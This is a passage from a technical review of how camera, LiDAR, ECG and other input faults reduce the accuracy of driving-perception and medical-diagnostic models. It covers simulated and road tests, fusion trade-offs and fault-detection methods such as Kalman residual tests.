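| Camera: displaced | 0.6 |
| Camera: changed brightness | 0.5 |
| Camera: dirt inside | 0.4 |
| LiDAR: deflected | 95.0 |
| LiDAR: displaced | 90.6 |
| LiDAR: lost beams | 60.8 |
| LiDAR: noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |

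The same gap between the sensors appeared under outside conditions. The camera's averages ranged from 0.2 scenarios for mist on the lens to 28.1 for overexposure, and the LiDAR's ranged from 65.7 for strong light to 87.4 for electromagnetic interference.

Apollo coped with camera faults that softened the picture but left outlines intact, such as mist and dust. It did much worse with faults that broke up edges and textures, such as a cracked lens. A subtle shift in the camera's white balance, the setting that corrects for the colour of the light, also caused violations in 9.4 scenarios on average, all involving traffic lights. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake green lights for red and stop in traffic, while a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through. LiDAR can't correct these mistakes because it doesn't detect a traffic light's colour.

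### The road tests

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. For each fault, they selected ten simulated violations and repeated the selection five times. To create the faults, they covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the LiDAR, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

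| Fault | Violations reproduced, on average |
|---|---|
| Covered camera lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Displaced LiDAR | 80% |
| Deflected LiDAR | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

These tests are good evidence that the simulated dangers were not just products of the simulator. But they do not show that a car with a deflected LiDAR fails 82% of the time, because the team started from situations in which the simulated car had already failed. The team also chose faults that had caused many violations, so the tests can't confirm that the faults Apollo tolerated in simulation are safe.

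### Why a shifted LiDAR is worse than a shifted camera

Like the detectors in the misalignment test described earlier, Apollo relies on the LiDAR to locate obstacles. It uses the camera mainly to help identify them. Tian and colleagues explain that the fusion software can use LiDAR data to correct the result when the camera shifts. But a shift in the LiDAR skews every distance and position it supplies, and the camera cannot replace them with equally precise measurements.

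A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a system combines two distance estimates by weighting each by the inverse of its variance, the standard method when errors are random. If the camera's typical error is 2 metres and the LiDAR's is 0.1 metres, the LiDAR gets a weight of

(1/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/2²) = 100/100.25 = 99.75%

A fault that shifts the camera's estimate by 1 metre moves the combined estimate by 2.5 millimetres, while the same shift in the LiDAR's estimate moves it by almost the full metre. The disagreement between the sensors would not look suspicious, because 1 metre is well within the camera's usual error. Apollo's fusion is more complicated, but any system that gives the most weight to its most precise sensor has the same weakness when a fault shifts that sensor's estimate.

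Strong light overexposes the camera and also occupies the LiDAR's light detectors, so both sensors lose the same part of the scene. Suppose a system reacts if either sensor detects a pedestrian, and each sensor misses one pedestrian in 20. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 400 encounters. If strong light blinds both in 1% of encounters, the rate rises to about one in 80. A better camera or LiDAR would hardly lower that rate unless the new sensor also withstood the light.

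### What the FADE figures leave open

In 95 of the 100 scenarios, Tian and colleagues found several deflections that caused a violation. This is not a failure rate on the road, because they searched for the worst settings. A small deflection could still be harmless in most of those scenarios. When they chose settings at random, they found far fewer violations.

The result also depends on how researchers model the fault. The team used the same search to test Apollo in the same scenarios with corruptions from an earlier benchmark. That benchmark's version of misalignment caused violations in 52.5 scenarios, compared with 95.9 for FADE's combination of deflection and displacement.

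The earlier benchmark also shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure of danger. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) reports that camera noise harmed fusion models more than LiDAR noise did, with robustness scores of about 74 for camera noise and 88 to 90 for LiDAR noise (higher is better). In Apollo, however, the same camera noise caused violations in 18.6 scenarios, while the two types of LiDAR noise caused them in 41.1 and 60.5. Apollo was not among the models behind the robustness scores, so its design may partly explain the reversal. But a detection score can fall by the same amount whether a model misidentifies a distant object or misplaces a nearby one, and only the second error is likely to cause a crash.

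Tian and colleagues did not grade the violations by severity, so a collision counts the same as a failure to arrive. They suggest that Apollo tolerates an ageing LiDAR better than outside interference because it can gradually rely more on other sensors, but they did not follow a LiDAR as it aged, so this remains a hypothesis. They tested only Apollo, and another driving system could use camera and LiDAR differently.

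### A second driving system

In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They injected faults into the LiDAR, the satellite positioning and the inertial unit's measurements of the car's turning rate (from a gyroscope), acceleration and orientation. Each signal either disappeared or became very noisy at one of five points on a city route, giving 50 runs with faults. Another 25 runs with normal sensor noise all ended safely.

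Autoware tolerated every fault in the satellite positioning, acceleration and orientation signals. It located itself mainly by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map, so it relied little on satellite positioning. Matos and colleagues warn that satellite positioning could matter more on an open motorway with few landmarks.

When the LiDAR signal disappeared, the car kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. When the LiDAR became very noisy, with errors of 2% to 10% of the distance, the car stopped and did not finish the route. By contrast, the car drove normally without a gyroscope signal but swerved when the signal was noisy, and some runs ended in collisions.

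Noisy gyroscope readings did more harm than missing ones because of how the software combines measurements. It skips a missing reading and relies on the next LiDAR match to correct the car's heading. But it uses a noisy reading that is in the expected format, which makes the estimated heading wrong until that correction arrives. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a 50% error in the turning rate puts the heading off by 1 degree in a tenth of a second.

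In the published review record, an anonymous reviewer objected that the results had to be compared with real data before they could be applied to a real vehicle. The reviewer also asked why the study had left out offsets, slow drift and stuck values, and pointed out that the findings described one configuration of Autoware. Matos and colleagues agreed that validation against real data was important, but left it and intermittent faults for later work. They still treated the LiDAR and gyroscope results as relative indicators of which faults matter most to the software they tested.

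The objection applies less to FADE because it included road tests, although these covered only five faults. Both studies found that losing or distorting LiDAR data is dangerous in a system built around LiDAR. The Autoware study injected no camera faults, so it provides no independent evidence of whether LiDAR can compensate for a faulty camera.

### Does fusion protect, or does it pass errors on?

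The argument for combining sensors is that different sensors fail in different ways. Camera noise cut the camera-only BEVFormer's score by 64% but BEVFusion's by only 6%. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliable 3D detection needs either LiDAR or much more robust camera models. This matters for cars that have cameras but no LiDAR, such as the Teslas in an investigation described in a later section. Apollo, a complete driving system, tolerated a shifted camera, which also supports the argument for combining sensors.

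Combining sensors can also do harm, because a fusion model can mix bad data from one sensor with good data from another. Many such models convert camera and LiDAR data into a shared map of the scene from above, known as a bird's-eye view, and detect objects in that map. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, argue that corrupted LiDAR features can overwhelm valid camera features in the combined map. Training makes this worse because the model learns to rely on the more informative LiDAR and never learns to work without it.

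When one sensor is faulty, a fused model often does worse than a model that uses only the healthy sensor. With a narrowed LiDAR field of view, BEVFusion scored 27.2, while BEVFormer scored 41.7 with cameras alone. Even a newer model designed to resist corruption has this problem. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, report that their fused model scored 47.3 with the same fault, while its camera-only version scored 53.3 on clean images.

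Faults that affect both sensors can also make fusion worse than a single sensor. In simulated fog on KITTI, the fusion model Focals Conv scored 44.6, while the LiDAR-only model PV-RCNN scored 79.5. On nuScenes, however, the fusion model BEVFusion scored higher than the LiDAR-only models in every weather condition. Dong and colleagues think that models trained on nuScenes resist bad weather better because the dataset already includes some bad weather.

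The two arguments therefore apply to different faults. Fusion protects well against camera noise, dirt and lost frames when the LiDAR is healthy, and against a modest loss of LiDAR points when the cameras are healthy. It protects poorly against a LiDAR that has moved, wrong data about the car's own motion, sensors that are out of sync, and any cause that disables both sensors together. It also helps little when the faulty sensor is the only one that can supply certain information, such as the colour of a traffic light.

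A fusion model that relies more on its cameras loses less accuracy to LiDAR errors and more to camera errors. Designers can shift this balance but may not be able to remove the trade-off. In Dong and colleagues' tests, camera noise lowered the score of the fusion model FUTR3D by 13% and that of TransFusion by only 2.5%. With wrong data on the car's motion, FUTR3D still scored 31.9, while TransFusion fell to 9.0.

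### Models built to tolerate a bad sensor

The most direct remedy is to remove a sensor at random during training, so that the model learns to work without it. CMT, the most resilient model in MSC-Bench, was an early example, according to *SARFusion* (2026). Essl and colleagues trained their model on a mixture of camera data, LiDAR data and both, and compared its mAP with those of BEVFusion and UniBEV, another model designed for missing sensors:

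| Model | Both sensors | No cameras | No LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |

BEVFusion detected almost nothing without LiDAR, even though all six cameras worked. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) describes this collapse as common in standard fusion models. It is avoidable, since *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a model, trained with sensors dropping out 15% of the time, that kept 67% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85% without cameras.

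Zhang and colleagues took a more elaborate approach. Their system, Grace-BEV, builds one camera map with the help of LiDAR and another without it. A small network examines the LiDAR features and calculates a number α between 0 and 1, then blends the two maps:

camera map = α × (map built with LiDAR) + (1 − α) × (map built without LiDAR)

A second network adjusts how much each part of this map and of the raw LiDAR data affects the final result. For most of the training, a quarter of the examples lacked LiDAR data and another quarter lacked camera images. Without LiDAR, the ordinary versions of the three detectors scored 0.0, while the best modified version scored 34.7. Accuracy on clean data also rose by up to 1.4 points, so this protection did not have to reduce accuracy in normal driving.

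Subtle errors have proved harder to protect against than missing sensors. SB-BEVFusion greatly improved on BEVFusion when a sensor was missing, but its NDS was only slightly higher under mild misalignment (59.2 compared with 58.4). Averaged over all the corruptions tested, SB-BEVFusion kept 77% of its score on clean data and BEVFusion kept 75%. SB-BEVFusion's main protection is to skip fusion when a sensor is absent, which does not help when a misaligned LiDAR is still sending data.

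Song and colleagues made more progress on misalignment. Their model scored 68.2 with camera and LiDAR misaligned, close to its clean score of 70.5, and 59.9 with the two out of sync. The team's earlier model, RoboFusion, had scored 58.5 and 40.9. However, they trained the image part of the new model on the same types of corruption used in the test, so the scores may overstate how well it would handle an unfamiliar fault. *SARFusion* raises a similar concern that many robust fusion methods target a fixed list of corruptions or the failure of a whole sensor. It proposes choosing between camera, LiDAR and fused data separately for each object, since a local fault may affect only part of the scene.

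Fusion can keep a model working despite a fault, but Possenti and colleagues point out that it can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty or why. Grace-BEV's α falls when the model benefits from relying less on LiDAR, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it is not a calibrated measure of the LiDAR's reliability. A car could therefore drive for months on its remaining good sensor, and a mechanic could not tell from the model's output that the other needs repair.

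## How much accuracy do diagnostic models lose?

Input errors rarely increase a diagnostic model's missed diagnoses and false alarms equally. Missed diagnoses lower its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, while false alarms lower its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, combines the two and can hide a dangerous change. If a fault makes a model miss 20 more cancers but raise 20 fewer false alarms, its accuracy stays the same.

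### Blur, low resolution and contrast in wrist X-rays

Fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, can be so faint that doctors overlook them. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for these fractures on 640 wrist X-rays from a Taiwanese hospital group. They degraded the same images in several ways and at several strengths. The numbers of missed fractures and false alarms below are calculated from their published rates.

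| Image | Accuracy | Missed fractures (of 295) | False alarms (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Blur, third of six levels | 80.8% | 22 | 101 |
| Blur, strongest | 72.0% | 47 | 132 |
| X-ray shrunk to 400 pixels wide | 71.9% | 25 | 155 |
| Grey noise, strongest | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| JPEG compression, second strongest | 86.1% | 54 | 35 |
| JPEG compression, strongest | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
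| Contrast adjustment, mildest | 88.8% | 50 | 22 |
| Contrast adjustment, strongest | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |

Blur and low resolution reduced accuracy the most, mainly by causing false alarms. Shrinking the X-rays to 400 pixels wide lowered specificity from 93% to 55%, while sensitivity stayed at about 91%.

The contrast adjustment had the opposite effect, making the model miss more fractures. It boosts contrast separately in each small area of the image, which can make an X-ray easier for a person to read. At its strongest setting, sensitivity fell from 91% to 54%, perhaps because the adjustment obscures the contrast along the fracture line. Accuracy was almost the same with the strongest grey noise, but the model missed 35 fractures with the noise, compared with 136 with the contrast adjustment. Even the mildest adjustment nearly doubled the number of missed fractures.

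The type of mistake a model makes can also change as the input degrades further. The second-strongest JPEG compression mostly added missed fractures, while the strongest added only false alarms. Lin, Yoon and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the model keeps 90% accuracy at 70% compression, but the figure in their results table is 86%.

How similar a degraded image looks to the original does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses. On a common similarity scale where 1 means identical, the second-mildest blur scored 0.976 and the mildest JPEG compression scored 0.983, but accuracy was 84.2% with the blur and 91.4% with the compression.

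The model was robust to some changes. Converting the images from 12 to 8 bits by a different method left accuracy at 91.9%. The few answers that changed were for images the model had scored as borderline, so even a tiny error can matter for those patients.

Most of these corruptions were artificial, but the team also took screenshots of the X-rays, as a doctor might when the original file is unavailable. Accuracy was 86.3% for screenshots of 900 by 1,050 pixels and 82.8% for 550 by 780. With a second viewing program it fell to 78.1%. Lin, Yoon and colleagues recommend zooming in on the bone before taking the screenshot. They tested one model on one bone and did not measure how often hospital images are as blurred as their test images.

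### Vision-language models under weak artefacts

Vision-language models link images with text, and many can answer written questions about a picture. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two medical models, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma. All date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to today's best models. The team used 100 normal and 100 diseased images each for brain MRI, chest X-rays and OCT, which shows the layers of the retina. They then added weak artefacts (noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation) that they judged would leave the images readable.

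The largest highlighted loss was on chest X-rays, where BiomedCLIP's accuracy fell from 0.760 on clean images to 0.466 with weak noise. Since half of the X-rays showed disease, random guessing would have scored 0.5.

The average losses were much smaller, at 10.5% of clean accuracy on X-rays, 9.1% on OCT and 3.3% on MRI. These averages are hard to interpret because some models performed close to chance on the clean images, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Llama 3.2, for example, classified most images as diseased with or without artefacts.

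On brain MRI, weak noise raised BiomedCLIP's accuracy from 0.770 to 0.801 because false alarms fell from about 41 to 18 in 100 healthy scans. But the model's sensitivity fell from 0.950 to 0.782, so it missed about 22 tumours in 100 instead of 5. On chest X-rays, artefacts tended to raise sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because artefacts can make the lungs look more opaque, which is also a sign of lung disease.

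Some artefacts improved performance. Cropping brain MRI images raised the score of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.739, 13% above its score on clean images, possibly because it removed the empty border around the head.

The team also counted refusals to answer as mistakes, and GPT-4o refused more often when asked to reason step by step. On chest X-rays with motion artefacts, its sensitivity was 0.809 when it could answer only with a category and 0.331 when it had to explain its reasoning. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from missing answers, which a doctor would notice, rather than wrong diagnoses.

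Cheng and colleagues also tested models on retinal photographs with real artefacts, which are more realistic than added noise. Most models were less accurate on poor but readable photographs than on good ones, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41%. However, the good and poor photographs came from separate sets of images, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

### Swapped and displaced ECG electrodes

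ECG models can tolerate many electrode swaps. In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects weak pumping by the heart's main chamber. They used ECGs from 681 patients, 98 of whom had the condition, and rearranged the leads to imitate every distinct result of swapping limb electrodes.

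The AUC was 0.971 for correct recordings. With swaps, it stayed above 0.9 in all but one arrangement, where it was 0.893. Sensitivity fell from 89.8% to 80.6% in the worst case, so the model missed about 19 of the 98 patients instead of 10. Simulated swaps are more realistic than most artificial corruptions because a real swap, too, only rearranges the same voltages. However, several members of the team work for the company that makes the model, and all the patients came from one hospital.

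A misplaced electrode is harder to simulate, because it records a voltage that the original ECG does not contain. *LVCG* (2026) reports that an ECG model tolerated moderate simulated displacement, but calls for tests on real misplaced electrodes.

Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, moved the electrodes of a commercial ECG machine on 30 people. The machine's AI program uses a normal heartbeat to assign one of four levels of risk that the person has atrial fibrillation at other times. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes.

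The team measured agreement with the first standard recording using a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.47 when they moved the chest electrodes up by one gap between the ribs and 0.33 when they moved them down. But it was also only 0.47 when they repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later, and 13 of the 30 people changed risk level in that repeat, four of them by two or three levels.

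The program gave identical results when it analysed the same stored recording twice, so the variation came from the signal. Hamada and colleagues conclude that moving the chest electrodes influences the estimate, but with only 30 people, the uncertainty is too large to separate that effect from the estimate's ordinary variation. The study measures the stability of the estimates rather than their accuracy, because it did not check which risk levels were correct.

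### Missing ECG leads

Losing most of the leads lowers performance far more than swapping them does. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) tested seven published models built for 12-lead ECGs with only one or two leads. With all 12 leads, the models' average AUCs across 24 test sets were between 0.860 and 0.897. With one or two, they fell by between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on the model and the leads.

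Part of the loss comes from how software represents a missing lead. Six of the seven models need 12 inputs, so the team filled the gaps with zeros, which look like a flat trace. The team's own model, RELAY, leaves out missing leads and lost only 0.08 to 0.13. When the team filled the gaps with zeros for RELAY too, its AUC on a separate test set fell by about 0.06.

Recordings from real devices gave similar results. On a handheld recorder, the seven models' AUC ranged from 0.413 to 0.808, and RELAY reached 0.876. An adhesive chest patch records a lead that matches none of the standard 12, so the team had to choose which model input should receive it. On the same recordings, one model's AUC ranged from 0.500 to 0.820 depending on that choice. A wrong lead label could therefore make a good signal useless to such a model.

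These tests overstate the effect of a typical fault, since a loose chest electrode removes one lead, not ten or eleven. When more leads remain, software can often reconstruct the missing ones. *BiMa-ECGSR* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt a 12-lead ECG from three leads. On two outside groups of patients, a diagnostic model's AUC on the rebuilt recordings was within 0.002 of its AUC on the real ones. The three leads came from standard hospital ECGs, so the test did not include the different electrode positions and noise of wearable devices.

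### Noise and poor contact

Muscle activity adds rapid, irregular voltages to an ECG. When Lee and colleagues added artificial muscle noise, their model's specificity fell from 94.0% to 84.7%, which raised the number of false alarms among the 583 patients without the condition from about 35 to about 89. Other disturbances, such as mains interference and a drifting baseline, made little difference.

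*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports another robust model, which classifies individual heartbeats. Its accuracy hardly changed until the noise had about a quarter of the signal's power. Even then the decline was small, though it was mostly in abnormal beats, which are rarer than normal ones and matter more for diagnosis. The experiment gave the model the correct position of every beat. In practice, noise can make software miss a beat or detect one that isn't there, so the loss of accuracy could be larger.

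Smartwatches usually detect atrial fibrillation with an optical pulse sensor, which is more sensitive to movement and a loose strap. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues, 2026) compares two detectors on 260,000 simulated 25-second wrist signals. One detector is a neural network that analyses the pulse wave directly. The other first measures how irregular the intervals between pulses are. The table shows the effect of a disturbance that lasts 12 of the 25 seconds.

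| Disturbance | Pulse-wave detector: sensitivity / specificity | Interval detector: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Poor skin contact | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.81 / 0.73 |
| Hand movement | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Forearm movement | 0.67 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Sensor shifts on the skin | 0.40 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.87 |

Poor contact mainly caused false alarms in the interval detector, probably because lost or false pulses make a regular heartbeat look irregular. A shifting sensor mainly made both detectors miss disease. The pulse-wave detector lost much of its performance as soon as a disturbance appeared, and longer disturbances made little further difference. The interval detector got steadily worse the longer the disturbance lasted.

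False alarms matter most when few people have the disease. Suppose 1,000 people each make one recording and 20 of them have atrial fibrillation at the time. With a clean signal, the interval detector misses about one of the 20 and raises 59 false alarms. With poor contact, it misses about four and raises 265.

Sološenko and colleagues based the artificial disturbances on ones they had extracted from real wrist recordings, which makes them more credible than random noise. But nearly half of each signal was corrupted in the cases shown here, and the detectors were trained on data from only 34 patients.

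Tests on real signals suggest a smaller loss from movement. In *Motion-Robust Multimodal Fusion of PPG and Accelerometer Signals*, Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues (2025) recorded 49 elderly heart patients with wristbands in a Finnish hospital and tested a rhythm model on 24 of them. The model used the wristband's motion sensor as well as its optical pulse signal. Its AUC, averaged equally over three rhythm classes, fell from just over 0.83 in the tenth of recordings with the least movement to about 0.76 in the tenth with the most. Accuracy stayed above 81% at every level of movement. Most of the test patients had a normal rhythm, so accuracy can stay high even as the model gets worse at recognising the rarer rhythms.

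The choice of method also mattered. Two simpler models, which used only the variation between pulse intervals, fell below 0.60 in the tenth with the most movement. Hospital patients move less than people at work or at the gym, so losses in everyday use could be larger.

### Missing and late values in patient records

The effect of faulty records is harder to measure because real records are incomplete even when every system works. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* describes missing risk factors as a major obstacle to running risk models in real time. A hospital that fills the gaps so that the model can run also has to know how much less accurate this makes the predictions.

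Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, simulated a data outage for two models that predict, 48 hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital. One model uses measurements and their trends, and the other also uses when and how often staff took the measurements. Pike trained both on 7,762 patients from one hospital and tested them on 43,878 patients from 204 others. With complete records, their AUCs were 0.819 and 0.818.

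Pike then deleted the last 12 hours of measurements without retraining the models. To separate the effect of losing recent data from that of having less data, Pike compared the results with those for records that had lost the same number of measurements at random. The measure was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Losing the recent measurements raised log loss by 0.007 for the first model and 0.032 for the second. An increase of 0.032 means that the geometric mean of p falls by about 3%.

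The second model lost more accuracy because it treats a lack of recent measurements as information about the patient, as a model can when troponin results disappear. In another experiment, Pike thinned out the measurements, which eliminated the benefit of using their timing. Retraining on equally thinned records restored that benefit. A hospital can retrain a model after a lasting change in its data, but not for a fault it hasn't noticed.

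The patients who get alerts can also change while the AUC stays the same. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, compared ways of handling missing values in a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 40,336 intensive care patients, in which 72% of the values were missing. For each method, they listed the 10% of test patients with the highest predicted risk.

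Most pairs of the eight methods that estimate missing values from the rest of the data had no statistically significant difference in AUC, but any two methods' lists shared only 67% to 86% of their patients. Carrying each patient's last result forward gave a higher AUC, but the resulting list shared only 57% to 62% of its patients with any other method's list.

AUC can miss such changes because it depends only on how patients with sepsis rank against those without it. If two patients without sepsis swap places in the ranking, the AUC stays the same, but the alert may go to a different person. About seven in ten patients on each list did not have sepsis, so many of the differences replaced one false alarm with another. Siddappa and colleagues also trained a separate model for each method. A fault that changes how missing values reach a model already in use could do more harm, because that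 model was trained on the old values.

Measurements from deployed models are scarce. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a Danish model that uses 84 variables to predict infection or the need for treatment in people with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL). When the team connected it to a hospital's record system, important variables were missing more often than expected. The team credits the model's many inputs, its handling of missing values and its confidence estimates with keeping the predictions trustworthy.

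A hospital needs the correct inputs, the faulty inputs and the patients' outcomes to measure how much accuracy a model loses from a real fault. The Mayo Clinic team lacked the outcomes, and not all of the accuracy loss in the DEPLOYR trial could be attributed to faulty data. Documented incidents of miscoded values show that wrong scores reached clinicians, but not how much accuracy the models lost.

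### Differences between hospitals

The same fault can do more harm in one hospital than in another. In Pike's tests, information about when measurements were taken improved predictions in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals and made them worse in the rest. The models had learned one hospital's routine, which did not always apply elsewhere.

*Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* describes a model that predicts whether residents of long-term care facilities will die within six months. Some facilities and regions kept more complete records than others, and missing assessments were statistically linked to mortality. For some inputs, the model treated a missing entry as the absence of the condition, which is more likely to be wrong in a facility that keeps poor records.

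Diagnosis coding also varies by county. MGH CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) describes an analysis of dementia codes in US hospital claims from more than 3,000 counties. Coding differed most from the national pattern in counties with more rural residents, more people eligible for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and more Black or Hispanic dementia patients. A model trained mainly on data from large teaching hospitals might therefore make more mistakes in those counties, but the analysis didn't measure model errors. The group's proposed correction improved predictions for six conditions, but only in synthetic records.

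### Would clinicians make the same mistakes?

A model's loss of accuracy is easier to judge if doctors have tried to read the same degraded input. Lin, Yoon and colleagues did not make that comparison, and neither did Cheng and colleagues. A radiologist might also miss fractures in the blurred X-rays, or might refuse to read them and ask for new ones.

*A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* offers a limited comparison of human readers and an ECG machine's software at one hospital. The software recognised none of the misplaced leads that the readers agreed on. The comparison favours the readers, because it could count only the misplacements they had recognised. The study also warns that such software often mistakes the effects of misplaced leads for signs of a heart attack or a weak heart. It tested whether the software noticed the misplaced leads, whereas Lee and colleagues tested whether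 their model could still detect disease despite them.

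## How does a vehicle detect a faulty sensor while driving?

A moving vehicle has no record of the true scene, so it can only check each sensor reading against a reference such as a fixed limit, a prediction from earlier readings or the output of another sensor. Simple checks of a single sensor catch large faults with little computation, but detecting that a sensor has moved or drifted requires a second source of information.

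### Self-tests and plausibility limits

A self-test feeds a component a known signal and checks the response. A camera chip can send the computer a test pattern with known pixel values, so any difference in the received pattern suggests a fault in the cable or memory. A LiDAR can measure part of each outgoing pulse with an internal light detector to check whether the laser is losing power. A radar can route a weak copy of its transmitted signal straight to its receiver to test the amplifier.

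These tests miss faults outside the circuit they check. A camera with a cracked lens still passes because the test pattern doesn't go through the lens. A LiDAR on a bent bracket also passes because its laser, detector and clock all work.

Plausibility limits reject physically impossible readings. If the measured distance to a car ahead drops from 60 to 50 metres in a tenth of a second, the two cars would have to be closing at 360 km/h. A limit on the rate of change would catch this error. A minimum on variation can catch a stuck sensor, since a working one always has some noise. However, the limits have to be wide enough for emergency braking and other rare events, and they miss any offset that stays within them. Limits on distance also miss the half-degree LiDAR rotation described earlier, because it doesn't change any distances.

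### Blocked and blurred cameras

Software can estimate how sharp a picture is from the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of four pixels crosses the edge of a parked car and has brightness values of 50, 50, 200 and 200. The differences are 0, 150 and 0, and their squares add up to 22,500. A blurred lens might turn the row into 50, 100, 150 and 200. The differences are now 50 each, and their squares add up to only 7,500, although the darkest and brightest values are the same. If the sum falls like this across the whole picture, that suggests blur.

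A lack of detail in the camera image could also mean that the car has driven into fog or is facing a blank wall. Fog softens distant objects more than near ones, while moisture behind the lens softens both, so comparing near and distant objects helps to tell fog from a fault. As the car drives, each part of the picture should show a changing mixture of road, sky and vehicles, so a patch that hardly changes for a minute is probably a mark on the lens, such as dirt. This check doesn't work while the car is parked.

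Neither check catches a fault that leaves edges sharp. A camera that has tilted still produces sharp images, and so does a camera with the slight colour shift that made Apollo misread traffic lights in the FADE experiments.

### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of some quantity and of how uncertain that estimate is. It predicts the next measurement, then uses the actual measurement to correct its estimate. The difference between the predicted and actual measurements, called the residual, can reveal a fault.

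Suppose a car estimates its position in three dimensions ten times a second. It predicts each new position from its wheel speeds and turning rate, then corrects the prediction with its satellite receiver. The residual is ν. The filter also calculates a matrix S, the expected covariance of ν, which describes how large the residual should normally be in each direction. The test combines them into one number:

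d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

If the sensor is healthy and the filter's noise assumptions are correct, d² is below 7.81 for 95% of three-dimensional measurements. This threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the expected standard deviation be 1 metre in each direction, with no correlation between them. Then d² is just the sum of the squared differences. An ordinary measurement might differ from the prediction by 0.5 metres east, −1.0 metre north and 0.8 metres up:

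d² = 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.64 = 1.89

The measurement passes the test. If a fault suddenly shifts the receiver's reported position 3 metres east, the eastward difference becomes 3.5 metres and d² rises to 13.89, which is high enough for the test to detect the jump.

Now suppose the receiver's reported position drifts east by 2 centimetres with each measurement, and the filter corrects its estimate by one fifth of every residual. The drift adds to the residual until one fifth of the added amount equals 2 centimetres, so the addition levels off at 10 centimetres. With the same ordinary noise as before, d² is 0.36 + 1.00 + 0.64 = 2.00, barely above the healthy value. After 15 seconds, the reported position is 3 metres off, as far as in the jump, and the filter's estimate is off by about 2.9 metres without triggering an alarm.

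Averaging the residuals makes drift easier to see. The average of 900 healthy residuals has a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres, so a steady residual of 10 centimetres would stand out. But collecting 900 residuals takes 90 seconds, and by then the receiver is 18 metres off.

The test can stop detecting even a jump. If the filter keeps using the faulty measurements, each update moves its estimate a fifth of the remaining distance towards them. After five updates, the 3-metre jump adds less than 1 metre to the residual. The measurements pass the test again within half a second, although the receiver's error has not changed. Designers can exclude measurements that fail, but then the prediction becomes less certain, S grows, and the test tolerates larger errors.

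The test also depends on a good model of how the vehicle moves and how noisy its sensors are. *A Hybrid Fault Diagnosis Method for Autonomous Driving Sensing Systems* notes that such precise models are often unavailable in practice. If the assumed noise is too small, healthy sensors constantly fail the test, and if it is too large, faulty sensors pass.

Because 5% of healthy measurements fail, software normally waits for repeated failures before it raises an alarm. This can hide an intermittent fault. The loose camera connector described earlier spoils only five frames at a time, so a rule that requires ten failures in a row never triggers an alarm. Possenti and colleagues point out that the period a detector checks, and how long failures must persist before it raises an alarm, should depend on whether the fault is transient, intermittent or permanent. For the loose connector, counting short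 dropouts over many trips would be more useful than any single alarm.

### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor can reveal a drift that a filter absorbs, as long as the two sensors do not drift in the same way. Jin and colleagues tested this approach using radar as the reference for camera and LiDAR. They injected 12 types of fault into nuScenes: seven in the LiDAR data, three in the camera images and two that misaligned the sensors in space or time.

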